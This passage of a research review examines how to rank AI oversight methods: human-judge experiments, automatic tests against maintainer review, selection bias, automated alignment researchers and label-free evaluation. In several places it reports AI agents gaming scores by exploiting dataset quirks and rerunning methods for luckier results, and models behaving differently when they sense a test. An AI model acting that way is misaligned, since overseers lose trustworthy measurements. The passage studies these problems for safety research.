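The list didn't improve accuracy. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for those who didn't. Among the first 67 participants, those with the list did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared among the other 39, who had revised instructions and a bonus for each correct answer. Domain experts judged only about 40% of the suggested questions likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might have produced a different result.

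In both groups, people became more confident in the model's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong, so extra checking didn't remove the error. Ten other people, who researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, scored 73% on average, and two of them outscored all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few to support a ranking, but their results suggest including unaided research as a baseline.

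Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people using a chat assistant had beaten both the assistant alone and people working alone. On the MMLU questions, people who went beyond a single exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. A possible explanation is that people used their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. This strategy works when people know things the model doesn't, but it helps little when they don't, which is the situation oversight methods are meant for.

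Rankings obtained with AI judges may come from experiments with the wrong starting conditions. In many debate experiments, the judge hears two sides without knowing which answer the model prefers. A person assessing a powerful system will often know, or be able to guess, what it claims. When assessing whether the system is aligned, they may start out inclined to trust it because it has been right about so much else. Recchia and colleagues suggest that future experiments should give judges this prior belief. They cite evidence that language models show confirmation bias too, so replacing the human judge with an AI one doesn't avoid the problem.

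In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, hearing both sides helped AI judges when the model was wrong and hurt them when it was right. In the first study, it also helped human judges when the model was wrong, but it didn't hurt them when the model was right. An experiment with AI judges could therefore make hearing both sides look more harmful than it would be for people. However, the two experiments also used different models, questions and forms of discussion, so the kind of judge may not explain the difference.

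### Automatic tests and expert review of the same work

Longer tasks raise another problem, because an automatic test may cover only part of what makes the work good. In software, researchers can directly compare whether a program passes its tests with whether an experienced developer judges it good enough to use.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) made this comparison on 18 tasks from two open-source projects. METR is an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. The tasks had taken human developers between 20 minutes and four hours. An AI agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the human-written tests 38% of the time, but METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its solutions and judged none ready to use. The four that had passed the tests still needed an estimated 26 minutes of work on average.

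Formatting problems were about as common in solutions that passed the tests (75%) as in those that failed (73%), which suggests that the tests were a poor guide to formatting. The sample is small, and because METR studied only one agent, the experiment can't show whether the order of systems changes. METR also notes that it selected tasks with many high-quality tests, and that these tasks may be more clearly defined than typical software work.

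METR (2026) repeated the comparison with five models. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses real software problems and scores solutions automatically. The maintainers approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so METR divided the approval rates for AI-written changes by 0.68 to allow for disagreement between reviewers.

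Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Success rates were about 24 percentage points lower under their review than under the automatic tests. METR also estimated each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time:

| Model | Solutions that passed the tests, out of about 95 | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
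|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 comes first by either measure, but GPT-5 drops from second to joint last. METR doesn't report a rank correlation. Its two columns of time horizons put six pairs of models in the same order and three in the opposite order, with one pair tied, so Kendall's tau is (6 − 3) / 10, or 0.3. Two unrelated rankings of five models typically give a tau about 0.4 above or below zero, so this is weak evidence either way.

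The individual positions shouldn't be given much weight, because Opus 4, GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on almost the same number of tasks. METR also warns that the time horizons require extrapolating beyond the lengths of the available tasks. It considers the large gap between tests and review reliable, but not the estimated difference in the rate of progress. Still, code quality plausibly explains GPT-5's fall. METR found its code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models, and the maintainers took this into account while the automatic tests largely ignored it.

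Both studies rank AI systems rather than oversight methods. The result could still matter for oversight, since a method that trains agents to pass tests might do better on tests, while one that uses reviewers' comments might do better in review. No published study seems to score several oversight methods both ways on the same long tasks. The tasks in the 2026 study weren't very long either. Their human-written solutions changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study. Work that lasts for weeks may contain errors that neither a quick review nor a set of tests would find.

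Expert decisions are also a flawed yardstick. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 attempts by AI agents to make software run faster and found that maintainers had accepted 57% of them. The maintainers usually decided quickly and without giving a reason. One project's owner accepted a change four minutes after opening it, without a written review. When the researchers re-ran rejected changes, most of the claimed improvements failed, so developers who rely on such claims without measuring them may be misled.

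A rejection doesn't always mean that the work was bad, either. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) sorted 353 rejected AI-written changes by the visible reason for their rejection. Of these, 35.7% showed evidence that the agent's work had failed. Another 31.2% were duplicates, went inactive or were rejected for other process reasons, and there was too little evidence to classify the rest. Evidence of failed work appeared in 47.8% of rejections for OpenAI's Codex but 24.2% for Devin, another coding agent. A ranking of agents by how often maintainers accept their work would therefore partly reflect how people use them.

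## What happens when methods are tuned on a proxy and then put to use

Experiments on oversight usually compare a few methods, each roughly as its inventors designed it. Developers who want the best result instead try many variants on a proxy task and use the highest-scoring one on other work. Choosing by score favours methods that scored well by luck, and real use brings conditions the proxy lacked.

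### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a developer tests 50 methods that are all equally good. Their measured scores will still differ, because a test has a limited number of questions and training involves chance. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s, then for each method:

measured score = true score + s × z

Here z is a random number with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that one such number falls below t is Φ(t), so the chance that all 50 do is Φ(t)^50. That chance is one half when Φ(t) is about 0.986, which makes t about 2.2. Half the time, then, the best of the 50 measured scores is more than 2.2 s above the truth. The average excess is slightly larger:

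average excess = s × ∫ t × 50 × φ(t) × Φ(t)^49 dt ≈ 2.25 s

φ is the height of the bell curve at t. On a test of 500 questions where every method's true accuracy is 75%, s is about 1.9 points, so the winner looks about 4.4 points better than it is.

| Equally good methods tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 s |
| 10 | 1.54 s |
| 50 | 2.25 s |
| 150 | 2.65 s |
| 1,000 | 3.24 s |

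The excess grows slowly, so a long search doesn't make a score worthless. It is also smaller when the methods mostly get the same questions wrong, because shared luck raises or lowers all their scores together. The distortion is worst when one side of a comparison has had more attempts. If someone tries four versions of an old method and 150 of a new one, and all are equally good, the best score for the new method will be about 1.6 s higher on average than the best score for the old one.

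Real methods differ in quality, and part of the winner's lead is then genuine. In an invented example, method effects have a standard deviation of 4 points, and interactions with the proxy task have one of 3 points. Measurement noise is negligible. For the best of 50 methods:

average lead on the proxy = 2.25 × √(4² + 3²) ≈ 11.3 points

average lead on an unrelated new task = 11.3 × 4² / (4² + 3²) ≈ 7.2 points

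The missing 4 points came from how well the method happened to suit the proxy. More test questions would reduce measurement noise but not this effect. The top method is still the best choice in this example because all the methods are equally prone to interactions between method and task. If some methods vary more from task to task than others, they will rank at the top more often than their quality justifies.

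### Automated researchers and weak-to-strong training

In an experiment published in April 2026, Wen and colleagues ran a large search of this kind using nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as automated researchers. Each copy worked on its own, proposing ideas for weak-to-strong training, running experiments and sending predictions to a server that returned a PGR. The copies shared findings and code with one another. The weak supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters, and the student was an untuned model with four billion.

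Wen and colleagues built three testbeds, each made of yes/no judgements. For each one, they tested on data like the training data and also on data that differed from it:

| Testbed | Training data | Test data that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two chat replies is better | HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 | RM-Bench and RewardBench 2 |
| Whether a maths solution is right | DAPO-Math-17K | Contest problems from AIME 2024 and 2025 |
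| Whether a program is right | Easy to medium problems from TACO | Medium-hard to very hard problems from TACO |

Two of the human researchers first spent seven days on the chat testbed tuning four methods from earlier work. These were training on all the weak labels, training only on the confident ones, an unsupervised method, and training the student to write critiques that help its supervisor. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23. The automated researchers reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000.

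The search overstates the result somewhat, because the automated researchers could request scores as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose between methods and so no longer gives an unbiased score. Simple luck is still a poor explanation for most of the gap. For the best of 1,000 equally good attempts to lead by 0.74 through luck alone, s would have to be about 0.23 on the PGR scale. But the automated researchers also built on earlier winners, so luck can accumulate in a way the simple formula doesn't cover.

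Some high scores had little to do with better supervision. The automated researchers found accidental patterns in the datasets that correlated with the right answers, as well as ways to exploit the scoring. Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of this, and the problem continued after they tried to patch it. According to Anthropic's summary of the project, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), they detected and disqualified these entries.

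More worryingly, some methods based on dataset patterns in maths and code also did well on test data that differed from the training data. Such data should expose a method that relies on quirks of its training set. The questions were new, but the two sets probably shared the same quirks because the same people had assembled both in similar ways. A method can therefore pass a transfer test between two checkable tasks by relying on quirks of how researchers build such tasks. An uncheckable task might not have those quirks.

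### Moving the winning ideas

Wen and colleagues ran the search on chat data because its patterns were harder to exploit, and kept maths and code to test whether ideas carried over. They tested two of the best ideas, allowing changes to settings such as the learning rate but not to the methods themselves. Anthropic reports that the best idea reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on code. The second, which relied on the student's unaided predictions, reached 0.75 on maths but made performance worse on code.

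The best idea stayed ahead of the second on both new testbeds, but its advantage over the human-tuned methods was much smaller on code than on chat. It scored 0.47 on code, about double what those methods achieved. The second idea did worse than the human-tuned methods on code, so a developer who adopted it for code because of its chat results would have done better with a method from the existing literature.

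Even in this test, the methods had some help they wouldn't have on an uncheckable task, because tuning a method's settings normally requires a score to show which settings work.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 followed, using Anthropic's production training systems and data on which chat replies people find helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The summary calls the tested idea the automated researchers' most effective one, but the technical account identifies it as a method that had reached 0.78 in the search. The idea that scored 0.97 therefore doesn't seem to have been tested on the production systems.

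The way this method works explains why it could fail. It first asks the untrained student which of two replies is better, in several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and turns the answers into a probability. It then estimates how reliable the supervisor is on examples of each sort, and combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(A is better | supervisor says B) = p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × c)

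Here p is the student's own probability that reply A is better. The supervisor picks B with probability e when A is better, and with probability c when B is better. Suppose e is 0.3, c is 0.7, and the supervisor picks B. If p is 0.8, the updated probability that A is better is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, and the method changes the label to A. If p is 0.55, the updated probability is about 34%, and the method keeps the supervisor's label. A student whose probabilities are mostly close to 50% therefore trains on roughly the supervisor's original labels.

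This is close to what Wen and colleagues think happened. On the production data, the student's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect they failed to draw those preferences out, since they only asked the model to choose A or B in a single word, without letting it reason first. They tried only one idea and one way of asking, so the trial is weak evidence about whether better versions would work. They also concluded that such ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models used in the search, and carry over only where those features recur.

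Wen and colleagues also found that approaches based on reinforcement learning or on examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, though they think these might work on more capable ones. The automated researchers would have had little reason to return to those approaches.

### Ten alignment failures

A later project, which gave automated researchers a different job, had more success with transfer. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner used automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small open models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and complying with disguised harmful requests. Five automated researchers worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, and each method they tried had about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

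The scoring made it hard to win by suiting a single test. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and for each one the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (trained model − untrained model) / (perfect score − untrained model)

This resembles PGR, but the ceiling is a perfect score instead of the score of a model trained on gold labels. The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. A method with fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, and a method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks gets zero overall.

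For every failure, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the automated researchers had never seen. Chen and colleagues then used that benchmark to choose one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it in two more ways. First, they applied it to larger models, between 1.8 and 4.7 times the size of the original (4.5 times for deception), and the gain persisted. Second, they used Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents new scenarios and talks with the model under test while another scores the worst behaviour in the conversation. The chosen methods beat the untrained models for almost every failure and conversation length. Nobody had used Petri scores to choose these methods, so the selection effect doesn't inflate those scores.

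However, in terms of the earlier decomposition, beating an untrained model shows only that a method's effect is positive on the new test. The method could still have dropped several places among its rivals. Chen and colleagues also found that Petri scores improved as scores on the original benchmarks rose, which suggests that the ranking carried over at least in part. In a side experiment, they accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel. These methods did at least as well on the original benchmarks as those from the ordinary search, but under Petri they did much better on power seeking and worse on giving in to users' beliefs. A developer with only the benchmark scores couldn't have predicted where they would do better or worse.

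When the automated researchers tuned their methods on a single benchmark, the results didn't generalize. The invented example of 50 methods shows why tuning on several benchmarks should help. If four proxy tasks have unrelated interactions, averaging over them cuts the standard deviation of the interactions from 3 points to 1.5 and raises the share of the winner's lead that carries over from 64% to about 88%. The calculation covers only interactions that differ between proxies, not an advantage a method has on all checkable tasks.

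The best methods also had a drawback that their scores didn't reflect. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could only catch large losses. Accuracy at following precise instructions fell for all ten winning methods, and it fell by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the methods that failed. Each drop was within its margin of error, but it is unlikely that all ten fell by chance. When a search allows small losses in one ability, we can expect it to find methods that trade some of that ability for gains elsewhere.

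Chen and colleagues compared the automated researchers' best methods with 30 ideas from 28 human safety researchers on seven of the ten failures. The automated researchers won on all seven. But their best score was the highest of roughly 150, as the paper acknowledges, while the people submitted about four ideas per failure and couldn't revise them after seeing results. Repeated measurement alone can also raise a score. A monitor flagged 39 of the automated researchers' 1,601 methods for cheating, and in 26 of those cases the researcher had rerun the same method to try for a luckier result. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, though the method was already effective.

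In a final trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and brought its Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. This time the search optimised the Petri score, so it was no longer an independent check.

The two projects are hard to compare directly because Wen and colleagues were developing methods for a flawed supervisor, whereas Chen and colleagues could use established benchmarks to judge whether each method worked. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Their project is good evidence that tuned training methods can generalize when several benchmarks define the target, but weaker evidence about methods for tasks that have no benchmark.

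### From tests to real use

A company can compare how a model behaves in tests before release with how it later behaves with users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), made this comparison for several releases in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. They took real conversations with an older model, stripped of identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted misbehaviour in these replies and, after the release, in real traffic.

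For 12 of the 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, the replayed conversations correctly predicted whether the problem would become more or less common. OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, on which models had previously misbehaved, got 7 of 13 right, about as good as guessing. Selection may be part of the problem here too, since some of those earlier failures were presumably chance, and a new model would then look improved on the same prompts without being any better in general. Williams and colleagues put more weight on such prompts being unrepresentative of ordinary use.

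They also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release. Like the high correlations between reward models of different sizes, this mostly reflects the task effect, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, assuming no change from the previous release did about as well on average. The 12 correct predictions out of 13 are better evidence that a test can rank two models correctly.

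The same AI graders labelled both the replayed conversations and the real ones, so misbehaviour that the graders can't recognise is missing from both counts. The agreement between the two counts shows that the replayed conversations were realistic, but not that the graders' labels were correct.

A model's awareness of being tested can also make its test results differ from its behaviour in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions in a safety test and in similar situations during real work. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.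 The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases but only 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

What the models thought the test was for seems to have mattered more than knowing that it was a test:

| What the model took the test to be measuring | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Respecting warnings (correct) | 61.3% |
| Resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material (wrong) | 22.8% |
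| All attempts | 46.1% |

A model that suspects a warning is a planted instruction has a reason to ignore it. Hsu and Arnesen checked this explanation by changing what they told the models. Telling them only that it was a test made no significant difference, while telling them its correct purpose and telling them a wrong one moved success rates substantially in opposite directions.

In a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use. This supports the view that a ranking can hold even when absolute scores don't. But the gap between test and real-use scores differed enough between models to reverse the order of some pairs. For example, if one model does 10.2 points better in real use than in the test and another does 37.4 points better, the second could trail by 20 points in the test and lead by 7.2 in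 real use. The result also rests on six models and, as the researchers acknowledge, a rough matching of test cases to real ones.

These comparisons rank finished models, not versions of the same model trained with different methods. A training method could raise a model's score by making it better at guessing a test's purpose. Suppose a model assumes the right purpose in half of its attempts and the wrong one in the other half, and succeeds at the rates in the table. It would score about 42%. A method that raised the share of right guesses to 90% would bring the score to about 57%. Someone tuning methods on this test could then rank that method first, even if the model respected warnings in real work no more often than before.

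The problem may grow with each generation of models. OpenAI found that as reinforcement learning went on, models reasoned more about how a situation is graded or overseen, which it calls metagaming. An environment that seemed realistic to one model may look artificial to its successor, so a test that once ranked models or methods well can stop doing so even if nobody changes it.

One remedy is to build the proxy from failures seen in use. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that could work alone for very long periods and that behaved badly in ways existing tests had missed. The company paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It says that improving on those tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but it gives no figures. Someone has to notice a failure before it can become a test, and on an uncheckable task the most important failures may go unnoticed.

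## What can be measured on tasks that nobody can check

On an uncheckable task, a developer can still compare the answers that different AI systems give. Experts may be able to rule out some answers, and the right answer may become known later. All of this is evidence about how oversight methods rank, though it is weaker than a full set of gold labels.

### Agreement between models

The simplest thing to measure without labels is how often two models give the same answer. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, used it to predict how image classifiers would do on unfamiliar photographs. Miller and colleagues had found a straight-line relationship between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones, but checking whether it holds for a particular set of new images requires labels. Baek and colleagues instead plotted how often pairs of classifiers agreed on familiar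 images against how often they agreed on new ones. Where accuracy followed a line, agreement followed one with nearly the same slope and height, so they could draw the line from unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy.

| New test data | R² for accuracy | R² for agreement | Average error of the predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected ImageNet photos | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points |
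| CIFAR-10 images with artificial fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 1.5 points |
| Satellite images from later years | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.3 points |
| Wildlife photos from other cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 5.0 points |
| Tumour slides from another hospital | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.5 points |

The last two rows are the most useful for choosing a method. A developer could have learned from agreement alone that accuracy at the familiar hospitals was a poor predictor of accuracy at the new one.

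The lines for accuracy and agreement coincided only for neural networks, and Baek and colleagues don't know why. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither relationship holds under every kind of change. Using the technique on an uncheckable task would require assuming that the two lines still coincide there. If all the models had picked up the same misconception, their agreement would stay high while their accuracy fell.

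### Disagreement as a warning about single answers

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, use a second model to spot answers that are likely to be wrong. The second model reads the first model's answer, and they measure how improbable it finds the text:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p over the pieces of the answer)

Here p is the probability the second model gives each piece of text (roughly a word) as it comes. If an answer has three pieces and the second model gives each a probability of 0.9, perplexity is about 1.1. If it gives one of them 0.01 instead, perplexity rises to about 5. In their example, a model says that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second model gives that date a low probability. They also tried a measure of how uncertain the second model is at each point in the answer.

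The table gives the AUC for detecting wrong answers, averaged over pairs of models with up to eight billion parameters. The right-hand column shows the result for whichever of the two measures did better, which slightly overstates their performance.

| Benchmark | First model's own uncertainty | Better measure from the second model |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, maths word problems | 0.58 | 0.62 |
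| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| TriviaQA, without a passage | 0.78 | 0.75 |

Only MMLU shows a clear gain. On GSM8K, having the second model solve the problem and comparing the two final answers did much better (about 0.90), but this takes more computation.

When Mistral-7B answered TriviaQA questions and Qwen-7B checked them, AUC for perplexity fell to 0.42, worse than guessing. The two models were almost equally accurate, and Gorbett and Jana think the signal disappears when the second model has the same knowledge gaps as the first. In every pair they tested, the second model was at least as accurate as the first, so they didn't test a weaker model checking a stronger one, which is the situation oversight methods are for.

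The technique also flags individual answers rather than ranking methods. A developer could rank methods by the average perplexity of their answers, but the top method would be the one whose answers most resemble the second model's own.

### Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapt a technique called peer prediction, which economists developed to get honest answers when nobody can verify them. Several models answer a question, and a separate "expert" model, which can be much weaker, estimates how likely each answer is. A model scores well if seeing its answer helps the expert predict the other models' answers:

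score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

If the expert gives another model's answer a probability of 0.2 at first and 0.5 after reading the answer being scored, the score is log(0.5 / 0.2), or about 0.92. The idea is that someone who understands a problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who doesn't understand it can't predict the answers of people who do.

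An expert model with seven billion parameters gave larger Llama models higher scores than smaller ones on about 37,000 questions from 85 subjects. Qiu, Carroll and Allen also compared honest answers with answers from models they had told to deceive. The scores separated honest from deceptive answers better when the expert was much smaller than the models it scored, including when those models were over 100 times its size. Asking a model directly to judge the answers did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Of the label-free measures, the expert's scores have the most direct evidence for cases where the supervisor is weaker than the models it evaluates.

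Their proof shows that answering honestly is each model's best strategy if the others are honest too, but it doesn't cover models that collude. Honesty here means only reporting what the model believes. If most models believe the same falsehood, a model that states it helps the expert predict the other models' answers, so it earns a good score.

### When models share their mistakes

Ranking methods from their answers alone is possible if their mistakes are unrelated. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) proves this for classifiers. A simplified version with yes/no questions shows how it works. If method A is right with probability a and method B with probability b, and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

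agreement of A and B = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Write AB for the left-hand side of the second line, and AC and BC for the same quantity for the other pairs among three methods. Then:

(2a − 1)² = AB × AC / BC

Suppose A, B and C are right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time. A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, so AB is 0.48, AC is 0.32 and BC is 0.24. The formula gives (2a − 1)² = 0.64, so a is 0.9, which is correct. Now suppose that B and C make some of the same mistakes and agree on 74% of questions instead of 62%, while nothing else changes:

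| Method | True accuracy | Estimate if mistakes are unrelated | Estimate if B and C share mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 90% | 78% |
| B | 80% | 80% | 92% |
| C | 70% | 70% | 78% |

The best method drops to a tie for last because its mistakes are the least similar to the other methods' mistakes. The agreement rates don't show the problem, because methods with unrelated mistakes could produce the same rates.

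Language models share many mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when different companies had built them, so the assumption that models make mistakes independently fails worst for the strongest models.

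*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all 37 models tested got wrong. All 37 chose the same wrong answer on one of these questions, and 36 did on each of six others.

Shared mistakes can reverse a ranking. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a large Qwen model judged written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a much larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model got 51%.

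Asking more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so on about 14% the vote missed a correct answer that some model had given.

*CoEval* (2026) shows that ranking without labels can work well under easier conditions. It used a panel of AI judges to rank 13 models on science and reasoning questions. Its ranking matched the gold ranking with a Kendall's tau of 0.87, compared with 0.76 for a plain average of the judges' scores. It gave more weight to questions that separate the models and to judges that agree with the panel. When the researchers added a judge that answered at random, its weight fell to zero. But the same rule would reduce the weight of a judge that was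 right when the rest of the panel shared a misconception. The models ranged from GPT-4o to a Llama model with one billion parameters, and models that far apart are much easier to rank than oversight methods a few points apart.

### Experts who can only rule an answer out

People can sometimes supply part of a label. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but be sure it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate accuracy from judgements like this. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The experimenter picks one of the K specialists at random and asks whether the answer in their field is right. A "yes" gives a full label, and a "no" rules out one option.

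Take the questions where the specialist said no, and call the AI system's accuracy on them A. If the system is right, its answer is never the one ruled out. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. So:

share of answers ruled out = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

A = 1 − (K − 1) × share of answers ruled out

With four options and 10% of the system's answers ruled out, accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.1, or 70%. If two oversight methods are tested on the same questions, the one with fewer answers ruled out ranks higher. A second method with 12% ruled out would have an accuracy of 64%. The 6-point gap in accuracy appears as a gap of only 2 points in the data, so the experimenter needs more questions to see it:

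partial labels needed = full labels needed × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

With four options and 70% accuracy, matching the precision of gold labels takes about 3.9 times as many partial labels. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, roughly as on a benchmark of Japanese financial reports that Yin and colleagues used, it takes 71 times as many. On MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options, 300 partial labels gave an average estimate of 77.0%, close to the 78.0% from all the gold labels. But the estimates from three runs had a standard deviation of 12.5 points, far too much to distinguish two similar methods.

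The formula assumes that every wrong option is equally likely to be ruled out. But if experts choose which option to reject, they may usually reject an absurd one. A system that is right 70% of the time might make all its mistakes on the most tempting wrong option, which the experts rule out one time in ten instead of one time in three. They would rule out 3% of its answers, and the formula would give its accuracy as 91%. A method that produces subtle mistakes would therefore rank above an equally accurate one that produces obvious mistakes.

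Picking the specialist at random prevents this if every specialist answers reliably. But the specialist responsible for the tempting option is probably the most likely to be unsure, and discarding "not sure" replies brings the bias back. Yin and colleagues didn't face this problem because they generated the ruled-out options from gold labels. Their experiments test the formula but not how well real specialists would do.

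The method also needs a list of at least three options that includes the right answer. Many debate experiments offer only two answers, so ruling one out identifies the right one. For a question such as what an honesty test implies about next year's models, there may be no specialist who can reliably rule out any of the options.

### Waiting for the answer

Some questions that nobody can check today may be checkable in a year, such as whether a forecast will come true or whether another laboratory will be able to repeat a finding. An experimenter can record each method's verdicts now and score them when the answers arrive. Bowkis and colleagues suggested testing on research problems that scientists solved after a model's training data ended. With these problems, the experimenter doesn't have to wait, as long as the solutions haven't leaked to the model.

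The questions that get answers first may not be typical. They tend to be short-term and about things that somebody measures, and researchers choose which findings to repeat. An experimenter can work out how much the missing answers could matter. Suppose two methods judge 200 questions, and after a year 120 have answers. Method A is right on 70% of those and method B on 64%. If A's lead on the other 80 questions is x points, then:

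A's lead on all questions = (120 × 6 + 80 × x) / 200

This is zero when x is −9, so B would have to lead by more than 9 points on the unanswered questions to come out ahead overall. If only 40 questions had answers, a lead of just over 1.5 points on the rest would be enough, so the same 6-point lead would be much weaker evidence.

Late answers are also often related, and fifty forecasts that all depend on one election provide much less evidence than fifty independent ones. The models will also probably have changed by the time the answers arrive. In the experiments by Burns and colleagues, which of two methods did better sometimes depended on the size of the student model, so a result for last year's model may not hold for this year's. Some questions never get an answer, such as whether a system that behaved well would have misbehaved in a situation that didn't arise.

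### Hiding the labels of whole task families

It is possible to test fairly directly whether rankings can be predicted for tasks without labels, by pretending that some checkable tasks have none. The test would go as follows:

1. Collect many families of checkable tasks, such as contract law, chess, bug-finding and medical diagnosis, and give the labels to someone who doesn't run the experiment.
2. Choose a measure of distance between families that needs no labels, such as differences in the length of the tasks or in how often people disagree about the answers.
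3. Release the labels for some families and use them to tune and rank the oversight methods.
4. Run the methods on the hidden families without further tuning, and write down which method will do best on each.
5. Reveal the hidden labels, count the correct predictions and plot the success rate against distance.

The experimenter has to choose the distance measure before seeing the results, because it is easy to find one afterwards that produces a smooth curve. The simplest prediction is that the method that won on the labelled families will win again. A second forecaster could predict from each method's assumptions, for example that the confidence term will do badly where true cases are rare. If the second forecaster's predictions were more accurate, that would support judging methods by their assumptions.

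With two methods, a coin flip is right half the time. The chance that it is right on at least nine of ten hidden families is:

(10 + 1) / 2^10 = 11 / 1,024 ≈ 0.011

Nine out of ten is therefore good evidence that the predictions beat chance, while eight out of ten has a probability of about 0.055 and is borderline. But ten families would often miss a rule that is useful without being excellent:

| How often the rule is really right | Chance of at least 9 out of 10 |
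|---|---|
| 50% | 1% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 90% | 74% |

An experimenter needs about 40 families to have an 80% chance of telling a rule that is right 70% of the time from a coin flip, at the usual 5% significance threshold. Comparing more methods helps because a random guess is less likely to be right. With five equally good methods, someone guessing the winner would have only about a 0.6% chance of being right on six or more of ten families.

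These figures assume that the families are independent. Ten sets of multiple-choice questions written in much the same way may amount to only two or three independent families. Hiding each family in turn and predicting it from all the others also makes the results overlap, because many of the predictions use the same data. If two methods are almost equal on a hidden family, the winner is partly luck, so the experimenter should also report how many points a developer would lose by following the prediction.

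The plot might look like this, with 20 invented families at each distance:

| Distance from the labelled families | Correct predictions | Probability of doing at least this well by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 19 of 20 | 0.00002 |
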